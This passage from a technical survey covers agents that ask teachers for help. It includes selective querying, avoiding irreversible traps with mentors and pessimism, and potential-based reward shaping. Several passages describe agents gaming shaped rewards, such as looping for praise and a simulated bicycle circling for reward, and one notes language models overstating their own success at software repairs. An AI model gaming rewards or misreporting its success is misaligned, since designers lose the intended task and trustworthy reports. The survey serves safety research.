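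The experiments needed far fewer queries. Viano and colleagues trained teachers for four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Each teacher was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The agents' networks also had two hidden layers, but with 2 to 64 units per layer. Agents that asked received answers on 10 rounds of their own runs, while the others received 10 traces. Over 50 random seeds, copying and DAgger performed well with 64 units per layer but got worse as the networks shrank. OVI did best across all sizes and still performed well with 2 units per layer. An earlier value-based method that doesn't ask generally got worse faster than OVI.

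This pattern fits the theory, but network width is only a rough measure of what an agent can represent. The experiments also used a simplified version of OVI that learns a single policy for all time steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Viano and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for training small language models from large ones.

### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

In DAgger, the agent asks the teacher about every state on its path, even where the answer is obvious. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, give a rule for skipping the obvious questions. Their teacher is noisy, so it may answer the same question differently each time, and the agent aims to find the action it recommends most often.

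With two actions, left and right, let f(x) be the probability that the teacher says "right" in state x minus the probability that it says "left". The absolute value of f(x) is the margin, which measures how clear the teacher's preference is. The agent keeps an estimate of f and a set of candidate functions that are still consistent with the answers so far. Let Δ(x) be the largest difference in state x between the estimate and any of these candidates. The agent asks if

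|estimate of f(x)| ≤ Δ(x).

Four places in a building show how the rule works:

| Place | Estimate of f | Remaining candidates | Δ | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| Loading bay | 0.6 | −0.3 to 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Long hall | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 | No |
| Back office | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |

Under the new rule, the agent stays silent only if all the remaining candidates for f predict that the teacher prefers the same action. As long as the true f is among them, that prediction is correct. In the loading bay, the estimate suggests that the teacher strongly prefers right, but at least one candidate predicts left, so the agent asks. In the long hall, the teacher barely has a preference, but every candidate predicts right, so the agent doesn't ask. Clouse's uncertainty rule depends only on whether the agent's action values are close, so an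 agent that followed it might ask in the long hall and not in the loading bay.

How many questions the agent asks depends heavily on the margin. Suppose the agent is learning about one place from scratch. A standard 95% bound puts Δ at about 2.7/√n after n answers, if we ignore a correction for checking the rule repeatedly. If the teacher says "right" 95% of the time, the agent typically stops asking after about 10 answers. At 80% it needs about 21, and at 55% about 740.

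Sekhari and colleagues first prove bounds for one-step decisions. Let T be the number of decisions and T_ε the number of those with a margin of at most ε. Let L be the regret of the method that estimates f, which is about log |F| for a finite set F of candidates. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent's regret is at most

εT_ε + L/ε,

and the number of queries is at most

T_ε + L·E/ε².

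Both bounds hold for whatever ε makes them smallest. E is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of states in which each answer could still surprise a learner who knew the earlier ones. For linear functions of d features, E is of order d. If the margin is always larger than some fixed ε, T_ε is zero, and apart from logarithmic factors neither bound grows with the number of decisions. However, Sekhari and colleagues construct a set of √T candidate functions for which any agent that makes fewer than √T queries can suffer a regret of at least √T.

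Their algorithm for longer tasks, RAVIOLI, applies the same test at every step of an episode. The bounds on its regret and number of queries grow only with the number of small-margin states on the path that the teacher's preferred actions would produce. For example, a driving instructor may be confident on an ordinary road but unsure what to do in a skid. If the instructor's preferred actions would never lead to a skid, that uncertainty doesn't raise the bounds.

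A noisy teacher also strengthens the case for asking. If a teacher names the better of two actions 62.5% of the time and follows its own suggestions through a 20-step task, only about 1 trace in 12,000 will be free of errors. An agent that asks can collect several answers about the same state and follow the majority. Sekhari and colleagues prove that in an H-step task, an agent with only noisy traces may need on the order of 2^H of them to come within 1/8 of the preferred policy's reward, even if the teacher's preferences are clear. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result, because their copying agent only has to match the noisy teacher, errors included.

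On the pole-balancing task, RAVIOLI matched agents that ask at every step while making significantly fewer queries. Sekhari and colleagues extend it to several teachers with different strengths, such as one who drives well on motorways and another in cities. The agent can then aim to follow the majority of the teachers who are confident in the current state, which may be better than following any one of them throughout.

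### Accepting a near tie

The 740 questions in the 55% case may be a waste if both actions lead to nearly the same result. Nagarajan and Ravindran, in *KWIK Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the agent to leave such cases unresolved. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of k known features, which for our robot might be the number of parcels delivered and the number of collisions. The agent knows how much of each feature will follow from every action, so only the teacher's weights are unknown.

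In each state, the agent goes through the actions and keeps the best one so far. A classifier predicts whether each new action is better than the current best. If the classifier outputs "I don't know", the agent asks the teacher which of the two it prefers, and the classifier learns from the reply.

An ordinary KWIK learner must be accurate whenever it answers, but a choice between "left" and "right" can't be approximately right. Nagarajan and Ravindran therefore require the classifier to be correct only if the two actions differ in value by more than a tolerance. Otherwise it may be wrong any number of times. Without this exception, the agent might need exponentially many questions to find the exact boundary. If the tolerance is ε/(A − 1) for A actions, an agent that has gone through all of them without asking has chosen one worth at most ε less than the best. Over a whole run, these losses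 can add up to as much as 10ε at γ = 0.9.

They give a suitable classifier only for the simplest case, in which a single number describes each comparison. The classifier divides the possible values into 2/ε segments and queries the teacher about each segment until there are enough answers to trust the majority. This takes on the order of (1/ε³) ln(2/(εδ)) queries, or about 6,000 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, before constant factors. For larger k, the guarantee depends on a classifier that they leave to future work.

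### Doing better than the teacher

Copying, DAgger, OVI, RAVIOLI and the KWIK agent learn without seeing rewards. Amortila and colleagues' DELPHI uses rewards, but its guarantee, like the others', only compares the agent with the teacher.

In *Ask to Learn*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) aim for a policy that is nearly optimal for the task, even if the teacher's is not. The agent starts with a fixed set of records and can't explore the real environment. For each query, it picks a state and a time step. The teacher, called a "collaborator", then picks the action according to its own fixed policy, and a simulator returns the reward and the next state. One of their motivating examples is cancer treatment, where researchers have combined a model of physicians' decisions with a simulated patient.

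The agent chooses where to ask, but the collaborator chooses which action to take there. If the collaborator turns right at a junction 5% of the time, the agent needs an average of 20 queries to see one right turn. If the collaborator always turns left, queries will never show what lies to the right, and the agent can learn about it only from the original records. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting limit on accuracy the certification limit.

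They spread the queries according to how much each combination of time step, state and action matters to the choice between policies. In a comparison of two policies, each combination contributes an uncertainty of Γ/N, where N is the number of times it has been observed and Γ measures how strongly chance variation there affects the difference in value. If both policies reach a state equally often and behave identically from then on, Γ is zero, and asking about that state does not help choose between them, however little the agent knows about it.

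The algorithm works in rounds and halves its target error each time. In each round it drops the policies whose estimated value is too far below the best. It then places new queries where they will best separate the remaining policies. It stops when it reaches the required accuracy, when only one policy is left, or when further queries can't reduce the uncertainty enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a policy returned after any round is at most that round's target.

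Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the number of queries that any method needs. Their algorithm comes close to an approximation of this bound, apart from a term that grows when the collaborator rarely takes some actions. In three synthetic tasks and a partly simulated drug-response problem, it needed 3 to 22 times fewer queries than methods that spread queries evenly or sent them wherever data was scarce. These experiments used a more efficient implementation because the algorithm as stated compares all deterministic policies, and there are about 7 × 10^23 of these with only 10 states, 5 time steps and 3 actions.

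## Can asking keep an agent out of mistakes it cannot undo?

With DAgger, the robot at the junction would learn what to do at the bottom of the staircase only after it had fallen there. Most of the other guarantees so far also allow a few falls, because they assume resets or leave out losses that the agent can no longer undo. But a robot surgeon or a spacecraft can't be reset, and its irreversible losses matter. In the setting considered here, the agent therefore gets no resets, and every loss counts from the first step.

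### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to illustrate the basic difficulty. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no way to tell which is which.

Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and consider two worlds that differ only in which of two actions leads where. If the agent takes the first of these actions with probability p, it ends up in Hell with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other. At least one of these probabilities is ½ or more, so in at least one world the agent's expected regret after T steps is at least (T − 1)/2, which grows linearly with T. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence before its first choice and can't undo that choice afterwards. A third action that safely gave ½ per step wouldn't help either. The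 agent would have regret of ½ per step in both worlds if it always chose that action, and would face the original gamble if it ever tried another.

Kosoy (2019) uses a similar pair of worlds in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* and adds that algorithms built for sublinear regret in worlds with resets eventually enter every trap they encounter.

The agent can solve the problem by asking one question of a teacher who knows the way to Heaven. But in a larger world it can't keep asking forever, so it needs a test for when it may act without asking.

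### An advisor who never enters a trap

In Kosoy's setting, the agent can delegate any step to an advisor, as in Clouse's "ask for help". The advisor then acts in the agent's place, and the agent sees both the action and the new state. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the best long-run average reward still within reach.
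- With a probability greater than ε, the advisor takes an action that is optimal for an agent that plans far enough ahead.

At the junction, an advisor who turns left 80% of the time and right 20% is ε-sane for ε = 0.1. Turning left loses a little reward but isn't a trap, since the robot can go right next time. An advisor who takes the stairs on one visit in a thousand fails the first condition, and one who always turns left fails the second.

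The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it, and under each the advisor is ε-sane. The agent already knows the rewards. It then works in intervals of T steps:

1. At the start of an interval, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and adopts the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
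2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on the list. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs on the new state and, if it delegated, on the advisor's action.
4. It removes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the check in step 2 until the interval ends, and delegates when there is none.

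The check works because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. If the advisor might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, that action is safe under the true hypothesis, provided the agent has not ruled the true one out. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe Kosoy's agent as taking only actions it has already seen the mentor take in the same state. Kosoy's published algorithm is less strict, because the agent may also infer from its hypotheses what the advisor might do.

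When the agent delegates, it also learns from the advisor's actions. Suppose turning right is best under one hypothesis, and under another the advisor always turns left. The first hypothesis implies that the advisor turns right more than 10% of the time. A single right turn refutes the second. If the advisor keeps turning left, each turn multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by less than 0.9, so 44 left turns reduce those odds by a factor of more than 100.

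Step 4 lets the agent take calculated risks. Suppose that under one far-fetched hypothesis, the advisor would never turn right. The agent can turn right once that hypothesis has become improbable enough. Without Step 4, it would delegate instead until an observation ruled the hypothesis out completely. However, there is a small probability, of order Nη, that the agent removes the true hypothesis and loses the protection it gave.

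### How close to the optimum, and how many delegations

Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of 1/(1 − γ). Total discounted regret grows no faster than the horizon to the power ¾, and the number of delegations no faster than the horizon to the power ¼, except with a small probability. Ignoring all other factors, the bounds for a horizon of 10,000 steps are a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations. For 100 million steps, they are 1,000,000 and 100, so the bound on average loss per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

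The other factors are large, however. The full bound on the average loss is

C [ N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(t + 1) ]^(1/4) (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where C is a constant, A is the number of actions and t reflects how costly a recoverable mistake can be. Suppose N = 10, ε = 0.1 and A = 3. Even with C = 1 and t = 0, the horizon must be about 3 × 10^11 steps before the bound falls below 0.1. The agent also has to know the discount factor in advance, because Kosoy's settings for T and η depend on it.

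The result is still stronger in one respect than most guarantees for agents with teachers, because the agent approaches optimal reward even if its advisor is mediocre. For example, when no action is dangerous, an advisor who acts at random counts as sane. Kosoy's agent still learns the best policy with this advisor, while an agent that always delegated would never improve.

An earlier version, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), proves a regret bound with the same exponent. In the work that preceded it, only the advisor saw the rewards, and the advisor had to choose the optimal action more often than any other. Regret in that setting grew as the horizon to the power ⅔, which is 10,000 for a horizon of a million steps, compared with about 31,600 for the merely sane advisor.

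A reader of the 2017 post, michaelcohen, objected that the result seemed to cover only ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and so can never be trapped. The reader cited a line in a proof that assumes every state is reachable from the start and discards any that aren't, and said this could leave only one state.

But the theorem does apply to environments with traps. The line removes only states that the agent could never enter, and it doesn't require that the agent be able to return to states it has left. The bottom of the staircase stays in the model because the agent can reach it from the junction, even though it can't get back. The line also belongs to a later proposition about corrupted states, not to the proof of the main theorem. Cohen and Hutter likewise describe the setting of the 2019 paper as non-ergodic.

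In a corrupted state, the reward signal or the advisor is no longer reliable, for instance because someone has tampered with it. The 2017 post extends the bound to such states if the advisor's own actions never lead from an uncorrupted state to a corrupted one and some nearly optimal action also avoids corruption. Kosoy calls this unrealistic for human advisors, since it assumes they can already avoid any catastrophe. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that its advisor could not mitigate alone.

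### Why a curious agent destroys itself

Kosoy's agent can safely aim for the optimum because the true environment is one of the few it considers. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider an agent that can't rule out any computable environment, including ones whose rules change over time.

Asymptotic optimality requires that, in any computable environment, an agent's value approach the best value still attainable from its current position. This standard is lenient, because an agent that has fallen down the stairs and cannot climb back up meets it automatically. Yet meeting it has been proved to lead to disaster.

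Suppose an agent has taken the stairs several times, been lucky each time, and decides never to take them again. Its experience is consistent with a computable world in which the next attempt would bring maximal reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in every computable world, including that one, so it must try again. The same argument applies after every attempt, so the agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up.

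If one of those courses has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation and compare it to being in a mental hospital where a patient may not even have a pen. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward for ever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

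As a child, one of the three wondered whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He was never going to test it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs can leave such questions unanswered. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a safe button always gives a reward of ½. A second button gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of ½ to the button never changing. With γ = 0.9, trying the second button at the first step raises the expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent has tried it at step 100 without success, another attempt would lower the expected average to at most about 0.455, so it stops trying. This is reasonable, but the agent then misses the higher reward if the button starts giving 1 at step 1,000.

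### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, explores only by handing control to a mentor. It keeps a probability distribution over environments and another over policies the mentor might be following. At each step it estimates how much it would learn from letting the mentor act for one step, two steps, and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

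Learning here means how far the agent's beliefs move, and those beliefs start with only finite uncertainty. If the probability of deferring stayed above some positive level, the agent would gain infinite information, which is impossible, so the probability goes to zero. By then the agent can predict the results of both its own policy and the mentor's, so it would notice if the mentor's policy were better. In the limit, the agent's value at least matches the mentor's.

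Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every later step. Some squares gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The mentor was useful even though it didn't know how to find reward, because it showed which squares were safe to enter.

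However, Mentee can still destroy itself when it isn't exploring. Suppose it believes the staircase leads to a reward of 2 per step with probability 0.9 and to nothing with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the expected value of the stairs is 0.9 × 20 = 18, compared with 14.2 for turning right. Mentee would go down without asking if it expected to learn little from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues say that only its exploration is safe.

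### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter address this gap by making the agent pessimistic. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps adding models, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a fraction β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among those models. In the staircase example with β = 0.95, the robot must keep both models. The worst-case value of taking the stairs is 0, so it turns right. With β = 0.85, it keeps only the favourable model and goes down.

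A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so this one also needs a mentor. At each step it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if its worst-case value is zero, because then it sees no plan that is certain to get any reward.

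The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as a robot going down a staircase. For any such event E, there is a possible model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, every observation fits this "doom model" exactly as well as it fits the true model. If β is high enough, the doom model therefore stays among those the agent considers. Any plan whose next action would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds another plan or defers.

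Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior probability of the doom model. The designers don't have to define E or even think of it. The agent's class of models must include the true environment, and a program must be able to recognise E within that class's limits on time and memory. If the mentor would never cause E either, E will probably never happen.

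The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long initial period, which would raise the probabilities of both the true model and the doom model. But the designers can't calculate w for a catastrophe that nobody has thought of, so they can't know whether β is high enough. The protection also ends once E has happened, so if the mentor ever takes the stairs, the theorem no longer limits the risk that the robot will follow.

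A pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half of the time. Cohen and Hutter expect such agents to outperform human mentors in complex environments too, because people often miss patterns in what they observe, but their argument for this is informal.

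Nobody can run this agent with a rich class of models, because updating beliefs over all of them is intractable. The results on value and queries also hold only in the limit, and they give no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor or how many questions it asks before then.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace beliefs about the world with a measure of distance between states. They first consider an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. The payoff at each step is the probability of getting through that step safely, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of the payoffs. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting through each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The usual goal of sublinear regret is therefore too weak, because it only requires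 the average added risk per step, compared with the mentor, to approach zero as the time horizon grows. The total added risk must also approach zero.

The agent never sees these payoffs, since in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns entirely from the mentor's answers. To carry an answer over to a new state, it relies on an assumption called local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the payoff for action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′,

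|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′),

where L is a fixed number. In other words, if the agent is in state s and does what the mentor would do in a nearby state s′, its chance of survival changes only slightly. With L = 2 and a distance of 0.01, the difference is at most 0.02.

Whether this is reasonable depends on how designers represent states. One step before the top of the staircase, the mentor goes straight ahead, but doing the same at the top is fatal. If the representation records only the robot's position in metres, the two states are close and L has to be large. A better representation would place them far apart. In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3.1 mm usually carries about the same risk as one of 3 mm, but if there is a sharp medical threshold at 3 mm, the two aren't really similar. The agent needs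 to know only the distance from its current state to earlier ones, not L or the representation itself.

Besides local generalization and a mentor, the agent needs the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Without this restriction, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that any agent whose query rate goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The class is simple enough if, for example, it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the best mistake bound that any learner can achieve when predicting the mentor's actions.

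Some simple policy classes fail this condition. Suppose the mentor turns back whenever a slope exceeds an exact limit the agent doesn't know. An adversary can force endless mistakes by always presenting slopes in the range where the agent is still unsure. The alternative condition covers this case. It requires a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of states on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. The environment must also be "smooth", meaning it draws each state from a distribution that isn't too concentrated, so the states can't be concentrated in the narrow range where the agent is unsure.

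### Three reductions

The later paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an MDP with irreversible transitions. The proof converts one kind of learner into another in three stages.

The first stage starts with an ordinary learner that predicts the mentor's action and is designed to see the correct answer at every step. Here the agent asks the mentor at random, on average k times in T steps, and the learner updates only on those answers. Mistakes between questions go uncorrected, so the learner makes about T/k times as many mistakes as it would with an answer at every step.

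The second stage adds the safety rule. The agent follows the learner's proposed action if the current state is within a distance ε of an earlier state in which the agent asked out of unfamiliarity and the mentor chose that same action. Otherwise it asks and does what the mentor does. For example, if the learner proposes "straight on" at the top of the stairs and the mentor has only said "turn" nearby, the agent asks. When the agent acts alone and is wrong, local generalization limits the added risk to Lε, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. The rule also can't make the agent ask too often, because a bounded region can contain only a limited number of states that are all more than ε apart.

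The third stage needs no change to the algorithm. Because the agent never sees payoffs, its behaviour can't depend on them, and the bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving into particular groups of states. The bound then shows that the agent is in any given group nearly as often as the mentor would be if the mentor had acted from the start. This small difference between the agent's and mentor's states can reduce reward by at most a small amount on each of the T steps, so the regret is at most T + 1 times the total added risk. If the total added risk approaches zero, regret is sublinear.

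This regret compares separate runs of the mentor and the agent from the first step, so it equals T − 1 if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell.

### What the rate means in practice

The final theorem sets k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. Both regret and the number of queries then grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors and terms for L, the complexity of the mentor's policy class, the smoothness of the environment and the size of the region the agent visits. Leaving out all of these gives the following figures:

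| Dimensions n | Queries in 1,000,000 steps | Steps before queries fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 31,600 | 10^8 |
| 3 | about 178,000 | 10^16 |
| 10 | about 534,000 | 10^44 |

For n = 1 and a million steps, ε is 0.001. The learner makes about T/k = 32 mistakes, each adding a risk of about 0.001, for a total risk of about 0.03. Multiplying this total by a million steps gives a regret of about 31,600, the same as the number of queries. Covering a line of length 1 with queries 0.001 apart takes about 1,000 of them, so nearly all the queries are the random ones that train the learner.

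When ten numbers describe a state (n = 10), the added risk is about 0.53, which is too high to guarantee safety, and the agent asks on more than half of its steps. A single camera image contains far more than ten numbers.

The agent aims to match the mentor's reward, not to reach the optimum. Because the algorithm ignores rewards, a robot whose mentor turns left can't learn that parcels earn more reward. Kosoy's agent would do better with an advisor who sometimes turns right, but only in a world with finitely many states and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in a finite world can eventually ask about every state, whereas a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

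They also say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The version they describe keeps a weight for every policy in a large set that approximates the mentor's whole class, which takes a lot of computation. They point to existing techniques that might avoid listing the policies. They also suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions. Finally, they assume that the agent observes the full state and knows which class the mentor's policy belongs to.

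The hardest requirement to meet is a perfect measure of distance. In practice this would amount to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. If the detector classifies a familiar state as new, the agent asks an unnecessary question. Classifying a new state as familiar is far more serious, because the agent then acts without help, and a single such error at the top of a staircase can cause harm it cannot undo. The language models that Kaddour and colleagues tested made this second kind of error, predicting that they would succeed at almost every software repair.

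## Does advice given as reward or as a nudge leave the optimal policy unchanged?

A person who can't tell the agent the right action may still notice when it does something useful, and press a button to praise it. If the agent adds each press to the task's reward, the policy that maximises the sum may do badly at the task.

### When praise is worth more than the goal

Suppose an agent starts at A, from which it can move to B. From B it can go back to A or step to the goal, which ends the episode and gives a reward of 4. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal from A is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. A teacher now adds a reward of 1 each time the agent moves from A to B, because that is progress, and nothing for going back. Going straight to the goal is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, but moving back and forth forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so the optimal policy is never to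 finish. Looping is better only if the teacher's reward is more than about 0.84 per move, so a smaller reward would have been harmless.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

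An obvious fix is for the teacher to subtract 1 whenever the agent returns to A. A round trip then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and looping forever is worth only 0.53. In a large task, though, nobody can check every possible loop by hand.

### A reward that cancels out

The slides explain a general remedy from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Instead of rewarding moves directly, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives the extra reward

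F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Setting Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and Φ(goal) = 0 reproduces the teacher's praise. Moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 1.11 − 0 = 1, as before. Moving back earns −1.11, which is discounted to −1 because it comes one step later, so the round trip adds zero. Going from A through B to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 1.11) = 3.6, the same as without praise.

The same cancellation happens on every path. Each state's potential is added to the discounted sum on arrival and subtracted on departure, except the starting state's, which is only subtracted. The value of a state s therefore falls by Φ(s) under every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If Φ(A) were 2 instead of 0, each round trip would lose the agent 0.38, and its total loss would be 2 whether it looped forever or finished. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason, which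 matters because few agents reach the exact optimum.

The potential of a state that ends the episode must be zero, because the agent never leaves that state, so the second term is never added. With Φ(goal) = −5, finishing would be worth 3.6 − 0.81 × 5 = −0.45, and looping would again be better. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches the end.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any extra reward without this form makes a suboptimal policy look best in some tasks. Such a reward may still be safe in a particular task, as praise of 0.5 is here, but a designer would have to know something about the task to be sure.

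A potential can make the optimal policy much easier to find, though it can't change which policy is optimal. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, here Φ(A) = 3.6 and Φ(B) = 4. The right move in each state then earns a total of 0, and going back from B earns −0.76, so an agent that looks only one step ahead already acts correctly. Anyone who knew these values would not need to train the agent, so in practice designers use estimates. In one of Ng and colleagues' tasks, the agent crosses a grid and each move works with a probability of 0.8, so they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another approach, in which designers write a plan for the task and the potential depends on how far the agent has got in it.

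For a Q-learning agent that keeps its estimates in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potential Φ(s) to each initial Q(s, a) and leaving the reward unchanged. Given the same experiences, a shaped agent and an agent initialized this way change their estimates by the same amounts. The advice therefore acts as an initial guess that experience can overwrite.

### Advice about actions

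A teacher often wants to recommend an action, and a potential over states can't express that. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the potential to pairs of a state and an action. In the version with the clearest theory, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next.

The value of each action now falls by Φ(s, a), which differs between the actions in a state, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses. Suppose the teacher recommends finishing from B and sets Φ(B, finish) = 1 and everything else to zero. The true values at B are 4 for finishing and 3.24 for going back once and finishing later. With the extra reward, the agent learns 3 for finishing and 3.24 for going back. If it chose the action with the higher learned value, it would go back, against the teacher's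 advice. Adding the potential back restores the value of finishing to 4, so the agent finishes.

This makes the method awkward for anyone who thinks in terms of rewards. A teacher who tries to encourage an action by giving it a potential of 1 actually penalizes the agent for taking it. To reward the action instead, the teacher would have to set suitable potentials for everything that might follow, which requires knowing how the environment works.

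### Turning any advice into a potential

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to spare the teacher this work. The teacher supplies any reward function R†, such as +1 for moving right or down on a grid. While the agent learns its usual Q-values, it also learns a second value function, Φ, from the negative of the teacher's reward, and uses the latest estimates of Φ as the potential. Once these estimates settle, Φ(s, a) equals −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. The shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) therefore equals R†(s, a) on average, so the agent receives the reward the teacher intended.

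Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged as long as Φ starts at zero. In one experiment, the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps, with advice to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Over the last tenth of 100 episodes, with the best discount factor for each method, their agent averaged 9,982 steps, compared with 9,511 for an agent that added the advice directly to the reward and 5,115 for one without advice. On a 20 × 20 grid, their agent learned faster than one without advice, while an agent that added the advice directly got worse with practice because it had found a loop.

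*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, showed that the claim is wrong. The original proof subtracts the potential at the first step, Φ₀, which is zero. Starting from any later time t, the same cancellation leaves −Φₜ, the negative of the current potential, which is no longer zero. The agent must therefore add the current Φₜ(s, a) to its Q-values before comparing them.

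The loop between A and B shows the error. Suppose the agent has been looping and its second value function has settled at −5.26 for moving to B, −4.74 for going back and 0 for finishing. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × (−4.74) + 5.26 = 1 for moving to B and 0 for going back, the same as the naive praise. At B, going back seems to be worth 4.74 and finishing 4, so the agent keeps looping. Adding the current potentials changes these values to 0 and 4, so the agent finishes.

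Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a 2 × 2 grid with a teacher who rewarded every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the original method never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration, while the corrected one did. When the teacher rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. They attribute this to good advice pushing Φ further and further below zero. The agent earned its shaping rewards under earlier, less negative values of Φ, then adds the latest, more negative value, which counts against the actions the teacher rewarded.

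They therefore leave the reward alone. In their method, PIES (policy invariant explicit shaping), the agent learns Q from the task's reward, learns Φ separately from the advice, and takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the agent learns without advice, so it reaches the optimal policy whenever an unadvised agent would. In tests, PIES found the best route despite the bad teacher. With good advice, it learned faster than the unadvised agent on the small grid, the 20 × 20 grid and the pole-balancing task.

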